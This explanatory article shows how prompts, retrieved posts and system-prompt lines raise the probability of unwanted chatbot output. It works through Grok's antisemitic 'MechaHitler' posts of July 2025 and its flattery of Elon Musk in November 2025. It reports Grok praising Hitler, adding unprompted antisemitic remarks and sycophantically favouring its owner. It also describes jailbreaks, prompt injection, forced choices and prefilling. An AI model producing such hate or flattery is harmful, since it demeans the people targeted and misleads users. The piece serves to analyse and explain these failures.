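# How prompts and conversation context make a chatbot more likely to say a phrase its developers wanted to avoid

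## How context changes what a chatbot is likely to say

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous collections of text. Developers try to keep their chatbots from producing things such as slurs, false accusations and praise of atrocities. Chatbots occasionally produce them anyway, sometimes in public, and the text that came before the reply is often an important reason. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of the text it receives, and those probabilities change when the text changes. It has no fixed list of permitted and forbidden sentences.

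### One token at a time

In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The model's context is all the text it receives before it answers.

The network uses the context to compute a score for each token in its vocabulary, which may contain 50,000 tokens or more. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four possible next words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The software picks one token, adds it to the context and runs the network again, repeating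 this until a special token ends the reply.

In greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same context always yields the same reply, and the text tends to be dull and repetitive. More often, the software samples, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. Before the softmax, it divides every score by a setting called the temperature. Lowering the temperature strengthens whatever preference the context has created, and raising it weakens that preference. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 and that of "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.02. At 10, the four words have nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27.

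Because a chatbot samples each reply from many possible ones, a screenshot of a single reply shows that the chatbot could produce those words in that context, but gives little idea of how likely they were.

### The probability of a phrase

The probability of a whole phrase follows from the chain rule, which Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, use to define a language model of this kind. For a phrase of three tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and a context c:

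P(x₁, x₂, x₃ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × P(x₃ | c, x₁, x₂)

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor is the probability of one token given the context and the earlier tokens of the phrase. The example here uses invented numbers to compare the probability of a three-token offensive phrase in a neutral context and in a loaded one, such as a long, hostile conversation on the phrase's subject.

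| | Neutral context | Loaded context | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.001 | 0.3 | 300 times |
| Second token, given the first | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 times |
| Third token, given the first two | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.06 times |
| Whole phrase | 0.00036 | 0.228 | about 630 times |

About one reply in 2,800 opens with the phrase in the neutral context, compared with more than one in five in the loaded context. The first token accounts for 88% of the increase in the phrase's log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its successive tokens. In natural logarithms, the increases are 5.70 for the first token, 0.69 for the second and 0.05 for the third, for a total of about 6.45.

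Once a model has begun a familiar phrase, it will usually finish it. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model that has produced "Charles" will very probably produce "Darwin" next. A loaded context therefore affects such a phrase mainly by making its opening more likely. In other phrases, the unlikely token comes later. An accusation might open with several bland words and become improbable only at a name, where the context would make most of its difference.

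The phrase also becomes more likely if somebody can write the start of the reply. With the first token already in place, the rest of the phrase has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 in the neutral context, which is higher than the probability of the whole phrase in the loaded context. Some companies have let programmers who use their models do this, which is called prefilling. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, a request that prefills the reply or sets the temperature can return an error.

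The formula gives the probability that a reply *begins* with the phrase. The probability that the phrase appears anywhere in the reply is at least as large, and computing it requires summing over all the text that might come before the phrase.

### Why training does not bring the probability to zero

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on pairs of replies to the same request. In each pair, people or another model preferred one reply and rejected the other. According to Jurafsky and Martin, this training produces a new model that is more likely to give the preferred replies and less likely to give the rejected ones. When a user asks how to embezzle money, for example, the preferred reply is a refusal.

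Training can make a token less likely, but it can't reduce the token's probability to zero if the model uses a softmax to compute probabilities. The softmax takes the exponential of each token's score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token keeps some probability. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) treats this as a drawback for applications that need true zeros. If training lowers an unlikely token's score by 10 and leaves the other scores alone, the token becomes about 22,000 times less likely but is still possible. The original text-prediction training also discourages zero probabilities. As Hewitt and colleagues explain, the penalty for a word that does occur grows without limit as the model's probability for it approaches zero, so a model does better by leaving a little probability on every word.

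Training changes how the network computes scores, but the scores still depend on the context. A token that training has made very unlikely after one request may be much more likely after another. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, under the assumptions of its mathematical framework, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, there are prompts that trigger it, with a probability that increases with the length of the prompt. The proof does not guarantee that anyone can find such prompts.

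Experiments show that safety training can leave a small probability of a harmful reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small safety-trained models 313 plainly harmful requests, with no trickery in the wording. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Large commercial models may well do better, so the increase from one reply to many matters more here than the exact percentages.

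Much of the software that runs language models discards unlikely tokens before choosing the next one. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities reach a total of p, often 0.95. Both rules set the probability of each discarded token to zero and scale up the probabilities of the kept tokens so that they add up to 1. *FlashSampling* (2026) reports that vLLM and FlashInfer, two software packages for running language models, apply top-k and then top-p.

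These rules discard more words in some contexts than in others. Hewitt and colleagues note that after "My name", the older model GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so top-p sampling at 0.95 discards every alternative, including sensible ones such as "was". After "The", it keeps more than ten thousand words.

With p at 0.95, the rule affects the invented phrase differently in the two contexts. In the neutral context, the phrase's first token has a probability of 0.001. If likelier tokens already cover 95% of the total, the rule removes that token, and no reply can open with the phrase. In the loaded context, the first token has a probability of 0.3 and all its rivals together have only 0.7, so the rule cannot remove it. The third token has a probability of 0.95, which reaches the threshold by itself, so the rule discards every alternative and the token becomes certain. This raises the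 probability of the whole phrase from 0.228 to at least 0.24. Discarding unlikely tokens can therefore rule out a phrase in ordinary conversation but have no effect, or make the phrase slightly more likely, in contexts where it is already likely. The rule is also part of the sampling software rather than the model, so anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own machine can switch it off.

### Who writes the context

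In a deployed chatbot, the user's latest message may be a small part of the context. Before it comes the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which the software places ahead of the conversation without showing it to the user. The one for Claude runs to thousands of tokens, Jurafsky and Martin report. Different people control the different parts:

| Part of the context | Who controls it |
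|---|---|
| System prompt | The company that made the model, the company that built the product on it, or both |
| The user's request and earlier messages | The user |
| The chatbot's earlier replies | Nobody directly: the software sampled them, in contexts that the others had shaped |
| Retrieved web pages, social media posts and documents | Whoever wrote them, often strangers; the developer decides what the software fetches |
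| Reasoning that the model produces before its answer | Nobody directly, as with the earlier replies |

The context includes the chatbot's own replies, which are easy to overlook. A hostile remark from any source becomes part of the context for everything that follows in the conversation. When a chatbot says something offensive in public, as Grok did in its antisemitic posts of July 2025, working out who is responsible starts with identifying who put what into the context.

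Developers label the parts of the context so that the model can treat them differently. The first Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2024) described how its models should behave, lists five roles for messages: platform (OpenAI itself), developer, user, assistant (the model) and tool (the output of other programs). A label does not always show who wrote the text, because the user role is also a catch-all for data that a developer wants to supply. A stranger's text can therefore carry the user label.

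OpenAI ranks the sources of instructions in a "chain of command". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, gives the order as platform, developer, user and then default guidelines, with untrusted data ignored by default. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) adds that the model should obey developers and users unless an instruction falls into a category that requires it to refuse or answer more safely. OpenAI's own instructions can also bias a reply. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company promises never to use system messages in products like ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose.

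The network computes its probabilities from the entire sequence, and the labels are themselves text in that sequence, so they don't isolate one part of the context from another. A model gives the system prompt priority over a stranger's post because training has made that behaviour likely, and the limits described above apply to it too.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and leading questions

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce what its training or instructions are meant to prevent. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* describes how many early ChatGPT jailbreaks worked by getting the model to act as a malicious character. A prompt injection is text from a third party, or from a data field, that the model treats as an instruction. If somebody hides a sentence addressed to chatbots in a web page, a user who asks for a summary of the page may get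 a reply that neither the user nor the developer wanted. The same order to insult someone is a jailbreak attempt if the user types it and a prompt injection if it arrives inside a retrieved post.

A user can make an unwanted reply more likely just by asking a leading question. Asking why some group is to blame for something, for example, assumes that the group is to blame and makes the chatbot more likely to agree. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) reported that models take on the style and persona implicit in a prompt and mostly continue in the same way. The paper used this tendency to make a model more helpful and less harmful, but a model can pick up a harmful style from a prompt in the same way.

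Small changes of wording can make a chatbot much more likely to give a harmful answer, even when nobody intends that effect. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to get past the models' training. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The researchers estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer to the original wording about once in eight million tries. For the paraphrase most likely to get a harmful answer, which had nearly the same meaning, they estimated a probability of 0.28. That was the highest of 25 estimates, so it isn't typical, and an estimate as small as one in eight million is bound to be rough. Still, a high probability of a harmful answer doesn't prove that the user attacked the system.

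### Exact words and objectionable meaning

So far the target has been an exact phrase, but a developer usually cares about any reply with the same objectionable meaning, and the two probabilities can be very different. The invented phrase has a probability of 0.00036 in the neutral context. Suppose 500 other replies express the same idea, each with a probability of 0.00001. Together they add 0.005, so the chance of an objectionable reply is about 15 times the chance of the phrase. The phrase's probability can also overstate the chance of an objectionable reply, because it includes replies that quote the phrase to condemn it.

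For an exact phrase, anyone with access to the model's probabilities can multiply them token by token. This is harder with models that reason before they answer, because the probability of the visible words is then a sum over all the reasoning that might have led to them. For a meaning, the sum runs over every reply that expresses it:

P(objectionable | c) = Σ P(x | c) × h(x, c)

Here x ranges over all possible replies, and h is 1 if reply x is objectionable in context c and 0 otherwise. Angell and colleagues call this quantity the query risk. Researchers have to estimate it from samples because there are too many possible replies to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 tokens.

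They also need a judge to supply h, which is a classifier or another language model that reads each reply and decides whether it counts. For harmful requests, Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores replies from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. For sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, they had a language model rate each reply from 0 to 100 and set the threshold at 50. The researchers acknowledge that judges make mistakes, and someone has to choose the threshold. Two studies of the same model and prompt can therefore get different probabilities just because their judges classify replies differently.

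## Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025

Users of the social network X can publicly ask Grok, a chatbot owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, a question by tagging @grok in a post. Grok often replies in a post of under 450 characters (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Its context can include earlier posts from the thread, so other users can influence its reply to the person who tagged it. On 8 July 2025, Grok's public account praised Hitler, repeated stereotypes about Jews and called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a character in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*.

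### From the announcement to the apology

Musk had been unhappy with Grok's politics for some time. In June he accused it of "parroting legacy media" and asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to use in training. Czopek found many false claims among the replies, including one that COVID-19 vaccines had killed millions. On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users would notice a difference.

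The next day, Grok answered a question about a viral post on cinema by complaining about "forced diversity" and other supposed biases in Hollywood, according to Know Your Meme's *MechaHitler (Grok)* (2025). *No, Grok, No*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces more of the thread. A user asked a leading question about whether a particular group was putting these themes into films, and Grok answered yes and pointed to Jewish executives.

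On Sunday 6 July, xAI edited Grok's published system prompt. The new version instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them well. Users soon complained that Grok had moved to the right. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a reply in which Grok called the election of more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

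At about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI changed some code that runs before the model receives a post. The company later said that this change accidentally put a set of old instructions back into Grok's context. The worst replies came on Tuesday 8 July. According to The Forward's *Calling itself 'MechaHitler,' Elon Musk's AI tool spreads antisemitic conspiracies*, Grok made antisemitic claims to several users before it "eventually" began to call itself MechaHitler.

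xAI disabled the public account's replies at 3:13 PM, a little over 16 hours after the code change. It also removed the "politically incorrect" instruction that day. A post from the account announced that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which sounds like a filter on finished replies, although the company gave no details.

On 9 July, Musk put the emphasis on users, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager "to please and be manipulated". Overnight on 11–12 July, xAI apologised for "horrific behavior" and blamed its own code, as Engadget reported in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI then published instructions in which it had asked Grok to adapt itself to users' posts, so the company had requested much of the compliance that Musk complained about.

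After Grok insulted political leaders in Poland and Turkey, Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission and Turkey blocked some access to Grok, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The Anti-Defamation League, which had defended Musk earlier in the year, called the update "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, resigned on 9 July without saying whether her decision was related to the posts.

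### Where the name came from

Evidence from the time suggests that users supplied the name MechaHitler in the best-known cases. According to Know Your Meme, whose entry is still provisional, the posts in which Grok called itself MechaHitler were largely replies to one user's post of 8 July. That post joked about Musk discovering that he had made MechaHitler, so the word was already in Grok's context. Journalists nevertheless often presented the name as Grok's own idea. The Intercept (2025), for example, wrote that the chatbot "recently gave itself a new name".

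Thezvi's comments on one screenshot imply that a user had also made Grok choose between two names, MechaHitler and an antisemitic coinage. A model that accepts such a question has two possible answers instead of thousands, and here either would have been embarrassing. The probability that a chatbot would call itself MechaHitler must be tiny in an ordinary conversation, but after this question it could easily have been a half or more.

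Anna Salamon, a reader quoted by thezvi, thought it unfair to describe Grok's answer as "proclaiming itself MechaHitler". Thezvi called the description "a bit of a stretch, but only a bit", arguing that the trick would not have worked on any other language model and that Grok had also described itself as "efficient, unyielding and engineered for maximum based output", which the question did not require.

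That boast may have come from an old instruction in Grok's context that day, which described Grok as a "maximally based and truth seeking AI". "Based" is internet slang for saying what one thinks without caring who objects. The word is common on X, so this is weak evidence, but the user may have supplied the name and xAI may have supplied part of the description.

It is unclear who used the name first. The joke about Musk may have been a comment on an earlier reply from Grok, and many of the posts are gone. Know Your Meme shows an X post from 2017 that uses the name, so Grok had probably learned it in training.

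Once Grok had used the name "MechaHitler", its own replies could make it more likely to use the name again. IBTimes UK's *'Mechahitler Grok' Goes on Pro-Nazi Tirade* (2025) reproduces a post in which Grok denied that Musk had "activated" anything and described "MechaHitler mode" as its default setting. Grok's quotation marks around "activate" suggest that it was answering a user who had used the word. Thezvi describes the general mechanism, in which a model that has begun to produce a certain kind of text goes on to predict what a writer of such text would say next.

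### Requested, suggested and unprovoked replies

Some users asked Grok for the words directly. The Ringer (2025) describes a user who asked it to give a verbal Nazi salute on behalf of hedgehogs, and Grok did, adding a joke. The reply shows that Grok would comply with the request, but it is little evidence of how often Grok would produce the phrase without being asked.

Grok praised Hitler after less explicit prompting. NPR traced the praise to the comments under a post by Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, a social network known for extremist content. A user asked Grok which 20th-century historical figure was "best suited to deal with this problem", meaning Jewish people. Grok answered that it was Hitler, "no question". The user had not written the name, but few other names fit the question. The context made "Hitler" likely, much as "Charles" makes "Darwin" likely. Grok could still have rejected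 the premise, or named Hitler and condemned him. When another user asked why Hitler would be effective, Czopek reports, Grok described the measures of the Holocaust with approval.

Other replies went well beyond the request. In one, Grok matched a woman in a screenshot from an old TikTok video to a troll's X account, though the two had no apparent connection. The account used a Jewish surname and had mocked children killed in the Texas floods, and Grok added an antisemitic remark about the surname without being asked. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* reported that Grok also raised the account's name in posts where nobody had mentioned it, and used the number 88, a neo-Nazi code, "without context or prompting".

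User manipulation explains these replies least well, but context can strongly influence a reply even when the person asking did nothing to provoke it. Newser's *Musk's Chatbot Begins Calling Itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), summarising a Rolling Stone report, says that Grok had apparently absorbed a large amount of antisemitic abuse that X users had directed at the troll account. If Grok's software retrieved some of that abuse, the model had hostile text about the surname in its context even when the question was neutral.

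Thezvi warns that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show the full context. People also had unlimited attempts to get shocking replies and shared the most shocking ones. Both points make it hard to call the reply in any particular screenshot unprovoked, but, as thezvi acknowledges, they don't account for an episode on this scale.

### xAI's three lines

To find the cause, xAI used ablation, which means removing parts of a system and testing what changes. There were eleven old instructions, and many were harmless, such as the one to answer in the language of the post. xAI concluded that three lines had caused the antisemitic posts.

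The first of these instructions described Grok as a chatbot that would "tell it like it is" and was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Refusals and cautious openings do not fit that description, so the instruction makes them less likely and blunt openings more likely. As with the invented phrase in the previous section, that can be enough to make a whole phrase much more likely. The instruction probably also made offensive replies more likely by association, because in the text models learn from, writers who say they are not afraid to offend often go on to say something offensive.

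The second line was "Understand the tone, context and language of the post", followed by an instruction to reflect that in the response. This explicitly asks for tone mirroring, which means adopting the style and hostility of the text being answered. The effect depends on the thread. In a string of antisemitic posts, the instruction makes Grok more likely to repeat their vocabulary and insinuations, and to use other phrases that tend to appear beside them, even if xAI wrote nothing about Jews in the prompt. xAI concluded that the line had led Grok to prioritise "adhering to prior posts in the thread" over answering responsibly or refusing.

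The third line was an instruction to reply "just like a human", to be engaging and not to repeat information from the original post. Chatbots often give stock refusals, but people arguing on X rarely do, so asking for a humanlike reply discourages them. The ban on repetition covered information but not tone, so Grok could still echo a post's hostility. To match a hostile post without restating it, a reply must add something new in the same spirit, such as another stereotype or a name the thread had only hinted at. This may partly explain why Grok's replies often went further than the questions, although xAI did not say so.

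An instruction's effect is hard to catch in testing when it depends on the thread. Suppose one thread in 1,000 is hostile, and the prompt's line about tone changes Grok's behaviour only in those threads.

| | Chance of an offensive reply, ordinary thread | Chance of an offensive reply, hostile thread | Offensive replies per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tone line | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 2 |
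| With the tone line | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20 | about 51 |

The line makes offensive replies about 25 times more common overall. Yet a tester who tried one reply in each of 1,000 typical threads would have only about a 5% chance of seeing an offensive one. Trolls are much more likely to get one, because they go straight to hostile threads or start their own. xAI wrote that it normally tests changes before release, including against "the distribution of personas on X", but it did not explain how this change got through.

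### What the ablation can show

xAI published its conclusion without the data. It gave no figures for how often Grok had produced objectionable replies with each line and without it. Nor did it describe the threads it had used, the number of replies it had sampled or the judge that had classified them. With rare replies and small samples, a line can look guilty or innocent by chance.

If xAI did the work carefully, its result is still valuable. Unlike outsiders, the company had the model, the full instructions and the original threads, including the deleted posts, so it could use an ablation to establish that a line in the instructions made a difference for that model in those threads. After deleting the old instructions, xAI also simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies and reported that the problem was gone. This is a good check on known cases but weaker evidence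 about threads that nobody had thought of.

The ablation does not rule out that the model contributed to the posts. Suppose that one model praises Hitler in a hostile thread when its context includes the three lines, while a second model with the same lines does not. Removing the lines would solve the problem, and so would switching to the second model. xAI reported the effect of changing the instructions but not the effect of changing the model. The company called the faulty code "independent of the underlying language model". This reasonably describes where the mistake was, but leaves open how much the model contributed.

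It is also difficult to measure how much each line of the prompt contributed if the lines' effects depend on one another. Perhaps the tone line does serious damage only when the line about causing offence has already made refusals unlikely. Removing either line would then stop most of the bad replies, so each would look like the whole cause.

### Rival explanations

Many people at the time blamed the "politically incorrect" instruction in the public system prompt. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond". New York Times tests, summarised by The Decoder, support that general point. After xAI added the instruction, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more political violence since 2016. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more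 than half of the newspaper's questions, though it still leaned left on social topics such as abortion.

The timing makes it less likely that this instruction was the main cause of the worst posts. It had been in place for about two days when they began, whereas the old instructions had returned only hours before. xAI evidently did not consider it the main cause, because it soon brought the instruction back. In the later version, which appears in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI asks for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims" but still encourages politically incorrect statements. xAI removed the line on 8 July but also shut down Grok's replies that day, so the removal did not test the line's effect.

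Timing is also a problem for xAI's account. The replies about Hollywood and the Democrats came before the code change of 7 July, so the old instructions cannot explain them. If Know Your Meme has the date right, the first Hollywood reply came a day before the "politically incorrect" instruction. Either something had already changed, or Grok would have agreed with such questions all along. Wyatt Walls, an independent tester quoted by thezvi, noted that a larger edit to the prompt had removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about X posts and search results. That edit may be the earlier change, since a model that relies more on X posts will repeat more of what they contain.

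Thezvi doubted that a prompt alone could have caused the posts. Thezvi wrote that adding the "politically incorrect" line to the system prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything like this, and that further training of the model was a more likely explanation. Testing that prediction would require keeping the instructions the same and changing the model, which xAI's experiment did not do and thezvi did not report doing. Thezvi also wrote this on 9 July, before anyone outside xAI knew about the three old lines. The objection is weaker against the instructions as a whole, one of which explicitly told Grok to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering.

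Musk blamed the model at about the time that xAI was saying it was not at fault. On 12 July, in posts that Maginative (2025) reproduced, he wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both left-wing answers and MechaHitler. He said he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Musk was describing a broader problem than the 16 hours of bad replies, so he did not directly contradict xAI's apology. But his complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model had little to do with those replies.

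Others suspected that the public account was already running a different model. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought the update was probably a "soft launch" of Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July. She said in Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* that fixing the problem would probably require retraining. Read reports in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* that Walls had the same suspicion. During the episode, Grok had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person as Elon Musk, and Grok 4 turned out to consult Musk's posts when users asked for its opinions. Read speculates that training had led the model to identify with Musk, but he also offers a badly worded prompt and new training data as possible explanations.

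According to both xAI and the reports that thezvi had seen, the trouble was confined to the public account, and people who used Grok privately got normal answers. This is one of the better pieces of evidence in xAI's favour. If both versions ran the same model, the difference must have come from the context and the surrounding software, but the comparison proves much less if the public account was secretly running Grok 4.

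Grok's own explanations are not reliable evidence of what caused the posts. On 8 July it attributed its remarks about surnames to Musk's "recent tweaks", and later that day it blamed "an earlier model iteration". A language model has no special access to the history of its own software. It produces a plausible explanation from its context, which that day included posts from many users speculating about the cause.

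The old instructions probably account for the sudden escalation on 8 July, because the timing fits and they called for the behaviour that followed. They could have this effect only because Grok's training still left it with an appreciable probability of giving such replies in hostile threads. The number of offensive posts also depended on how many people tried to elicit them. NPR reported that neo-Nazi accounts were goading Grok, and xAI cited "increased abusive usage" when it explained the shutdown. Some of the growth during the day may therefore have come from more people trying to provoke Grok rather than from any further change in the model.

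### Grok 4's surname

On 13 July, Riley Goodside asked Grok 4 Heavy, a version that cost $300 a month, to give its surname and no other text. It answered "Hitler" in five separate chats, according to TechIssuesToday. If the probability of that answer were below about 0.55, five in a row would happen less than one time in twenty, so the result was not a fluke under Goodside's conditions. Other users got "Smith", "4" or "none", and some got "Hitler" from the ordinary Grok 4.

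xAI explained the problem in a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 15 July. Grok 4 has no surname, so when a user asked for one it searched the web. The results included what xAI called "a viral meme where it called itself 'MechaHitler'", and Grok based its answer on them. Here the user had asked an innocent question, and the developer's system prompt had not requested anything offensive. The damaging text came from retrieved pages.

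Those pages existed because of what Grok had posted the week before. Users had put the name MechaHitler into Grok's context, Grok had repeated it, and people had shared the screenshots. News organisations then published headlines saying that Grok was calling itself MechaHitler. These headlines closely matched searches for Grok's name. They also made the name look like Grok's deliberate choice, because they left out the user's part in the original exchange. A reply that had depended on a particular thread could now influence a new conversation with someone who had never seen that thread.

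xAI responded by editing the system prompt again. For questions about Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences, the new text warned that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted". It told Grok to rely on its own knowledge and values, and to avoid searching in such cases. xAI later added the words "even when asked".

The edit interrupts the loop by making Grok less likely to search and less likely to believe the results if it does. The articles remain on the web, and a user can still paste one into the conversation. Later models may also learn the association directly, since their training text will probably include reports of the episode.

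Two other changes addressed related weaknesses. One, which The Decoder listed after the apology, let Grok ignore a user's restrictions when a subjective political question forced "a certain format or partisan response". That would help with demands for one-word answers, and perhaps with forced choices like the one between two names. The other change was for Grok 4, which tended to look up Musk's views before giving an opinion. xAI instructed it to base its answers on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". xAI added in a system prompt comment, reported by The Decoder (2025), that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

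## Grok's praise of Elon Musk in November 2025

Four months after its antisemitic posts, Grok's public account on X began ranking Elon Musk above nearly everyone users compared him with. Musk again blamed the people who wrote the prompts, while some journalists suspected that xAI had changed Grok to flatter its owner. A few users asked Grok the same question twice, changing only the name. This is the right kind of test, but nobody seems to have repeated it often enough to show which explanation is correct.

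### From LeBron James to Jesus

On 19 November 2025, an X user asked Grok whether Musk or the basketball player LeBron James was fitter. According to Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein*, Grok acknowledged James's "raw athleticism" but gave Musk the edge in "holistic fitness" because he worked 80 to 100 hours a week. When the user told Grok to choose one, it chose Musk.

Other users asked Grok to compare Musk with other people. Grok rated him smarter than Albert Einstein and, as Salon's *Genius-level intellect* reported, better-looking than Brad Pitt. The Verge's *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* lists a reply that ranked him above Jesus at resurrection. Grok favored someone else at least once, when asked which of three men it would send to bat with a baseball game on the line. It picked the Dodgers star Shohei Ohtani over Musk "hands down", according to EssentiallySports'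 *Grok's Bizarre Elon Musk Hype Train Ends Abruptly*.

On 20 November, Musk wrote that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me". Many of Grok's replies disappeared from X, including some it had sent to a TechCrunch reporter (*Grok says Elon Musk is better than basically everyone except Shohei Ohtani*, 2025). When Engadget asked xAI about the deletions, the company replied "Legacy Media Lies" (*Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*). The surviving examples are mostly screenshots that people saved because they were funny.

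### Open questions, forced choices and absurd comparisons

Musk did not say which prompts he meant, and his explanation fits some of them much better than others.

The journalist Jules Suzdaltsev asked Grok for the single greatest person in modern history and demanded a one-name answer. Grok answered "Elon Musk" and added two sentences of praise. As MobileSyrup pointed out, the question did not mention Musk, and hundreds of other people would have been plausible answers. But Suzdaltsev ruled out a cautious reply by asking for one name, much as Riley Goodside had by asking Grok 4 for its surname and nothing else. Musk's name could also have entered the context through posts on X, which Grok can retrieve, because users there were by then posting a great deal about Grok's praise of him.

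A forced choice asks the model to pick from two or three names. Cracked's *The Most Entertaining Moments from Grok's Praise of Elon Musk on X* quotes a user who asked Grok whether it would use the first pick of the 1998 NFL draft on Peyton Manning, Ryan Leaf or Musk. Grok chose Musk "without hesitation". A model choosing at random would name Musk a third of the time, but one that relied on writing about football would almost always choose Manning, so Grok's answer is still evidence of a preference.

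Such questions are hard to call adversarial, because people often ask Grok to choose between famous names. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) used a language model to sort 169,137 exchanges between X users and Grok from spring 2025. It classed 12.5% of the prompts as debate, a category whose examples include a question about whether Messi or Ronaldo is the best footballer.

Earlier messages in a conversation can also influence a forced choice. According to BroBible's *Grok Makes Ridiculous Claim That Elon Musk Is Fitter Than LeBron James*, the question about James followed an answer comparing Musk's fitness with that of the singer Billie Eilish. In what appears to be the same exchange, MobileSyrup quotes Grok as choosing Musk and explaining that fitness is "resilience under fire". Having that definition in the context made Grok much more likely to choose Musk over a professional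 athlete, and its answer about James similarly defined true fitness as "thriving under unrelenting pressure".

Grok's answers about a fight between Musk and Mike Tyson also varied. According to Gizmodo, it told one user that Tyson at his peak would "overwhelm Elon physically in a straight fight". Know Your Meme's *Grok 4.1 Glazing Elon Musk* reproduces a reply about a fight in 2025, which has Musk winning "through grit and ingenuity". The date may have affected the answer, since Tyson was 59 by then, or the software may have sampled two different replies by chance.

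Most of the embarrassment in the deliberately absurd comparisons came from users' questions, such as whether Musk would make a better communist than Stalin or be the best at drinking urine. Grok was very unlikely to raise these subjects by itself, and The Verge says that it gave some of the cruder answers only "if pressed" and tended to talk about rockets instead. Musk's complaint is therefore fair about the subjects, but the questions did not require Grok to pick him. Nothing is publicly known about his ability at most of these activities, so facts in the training text are unlikely to explain why Grok kept picking him.

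### Changing one thing at a time

To find out what produced the praise, a tester would change one part of the context, sample many replies to each version, and compare how often a judge finds that Grok favoured Musk.

| Change to the context | What a large drop in praise would suggest | Published attempts from November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace Musk's name with another person's | Grok treats Musk differently from other people | Two pairs of questions, with Bill Gates as the other name |
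| Leave the name out | The name itself affects the verdict | One pair of questions about two photographs |
| Ask neutrally in a new thread, allowing "neither" | The wording or the earlier replies produced much of the praise | None found |
| Remove the system prompt | The developer's instructions produced much of the praise | None found, though a reporter tried the private chatbot |

One name swap came from Roman Helmet Guy, an X user who had been arguing with Musk about the fall of the Roman Empire, which Musk blamed on population decline. In screenshots that Gizmodo described, Grok agreed with this theory when the user attributed it to Musk and rejected it when he attributed it to Gates. However, Musk had argued for the theory in public, and if Grok searched and found no sign that Gates had, that might have made it more sceptical.

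The other swap concerned England's break with the Catholic Church. When asked whether it agreed with Musk that the break was inevitable regardless of Henry VIII's marriage, Grok said "Yes, I largely agree". When the question named Gates instead, Grok said it did not fully agree but that he was pointing to "a very real and powerful set of deeper currents" that had made a break highly likely. A judge that looked only for "yes" or "no" would record a complete reversal, even though the two replies make nearly the same historical argument with a small difference in tone.

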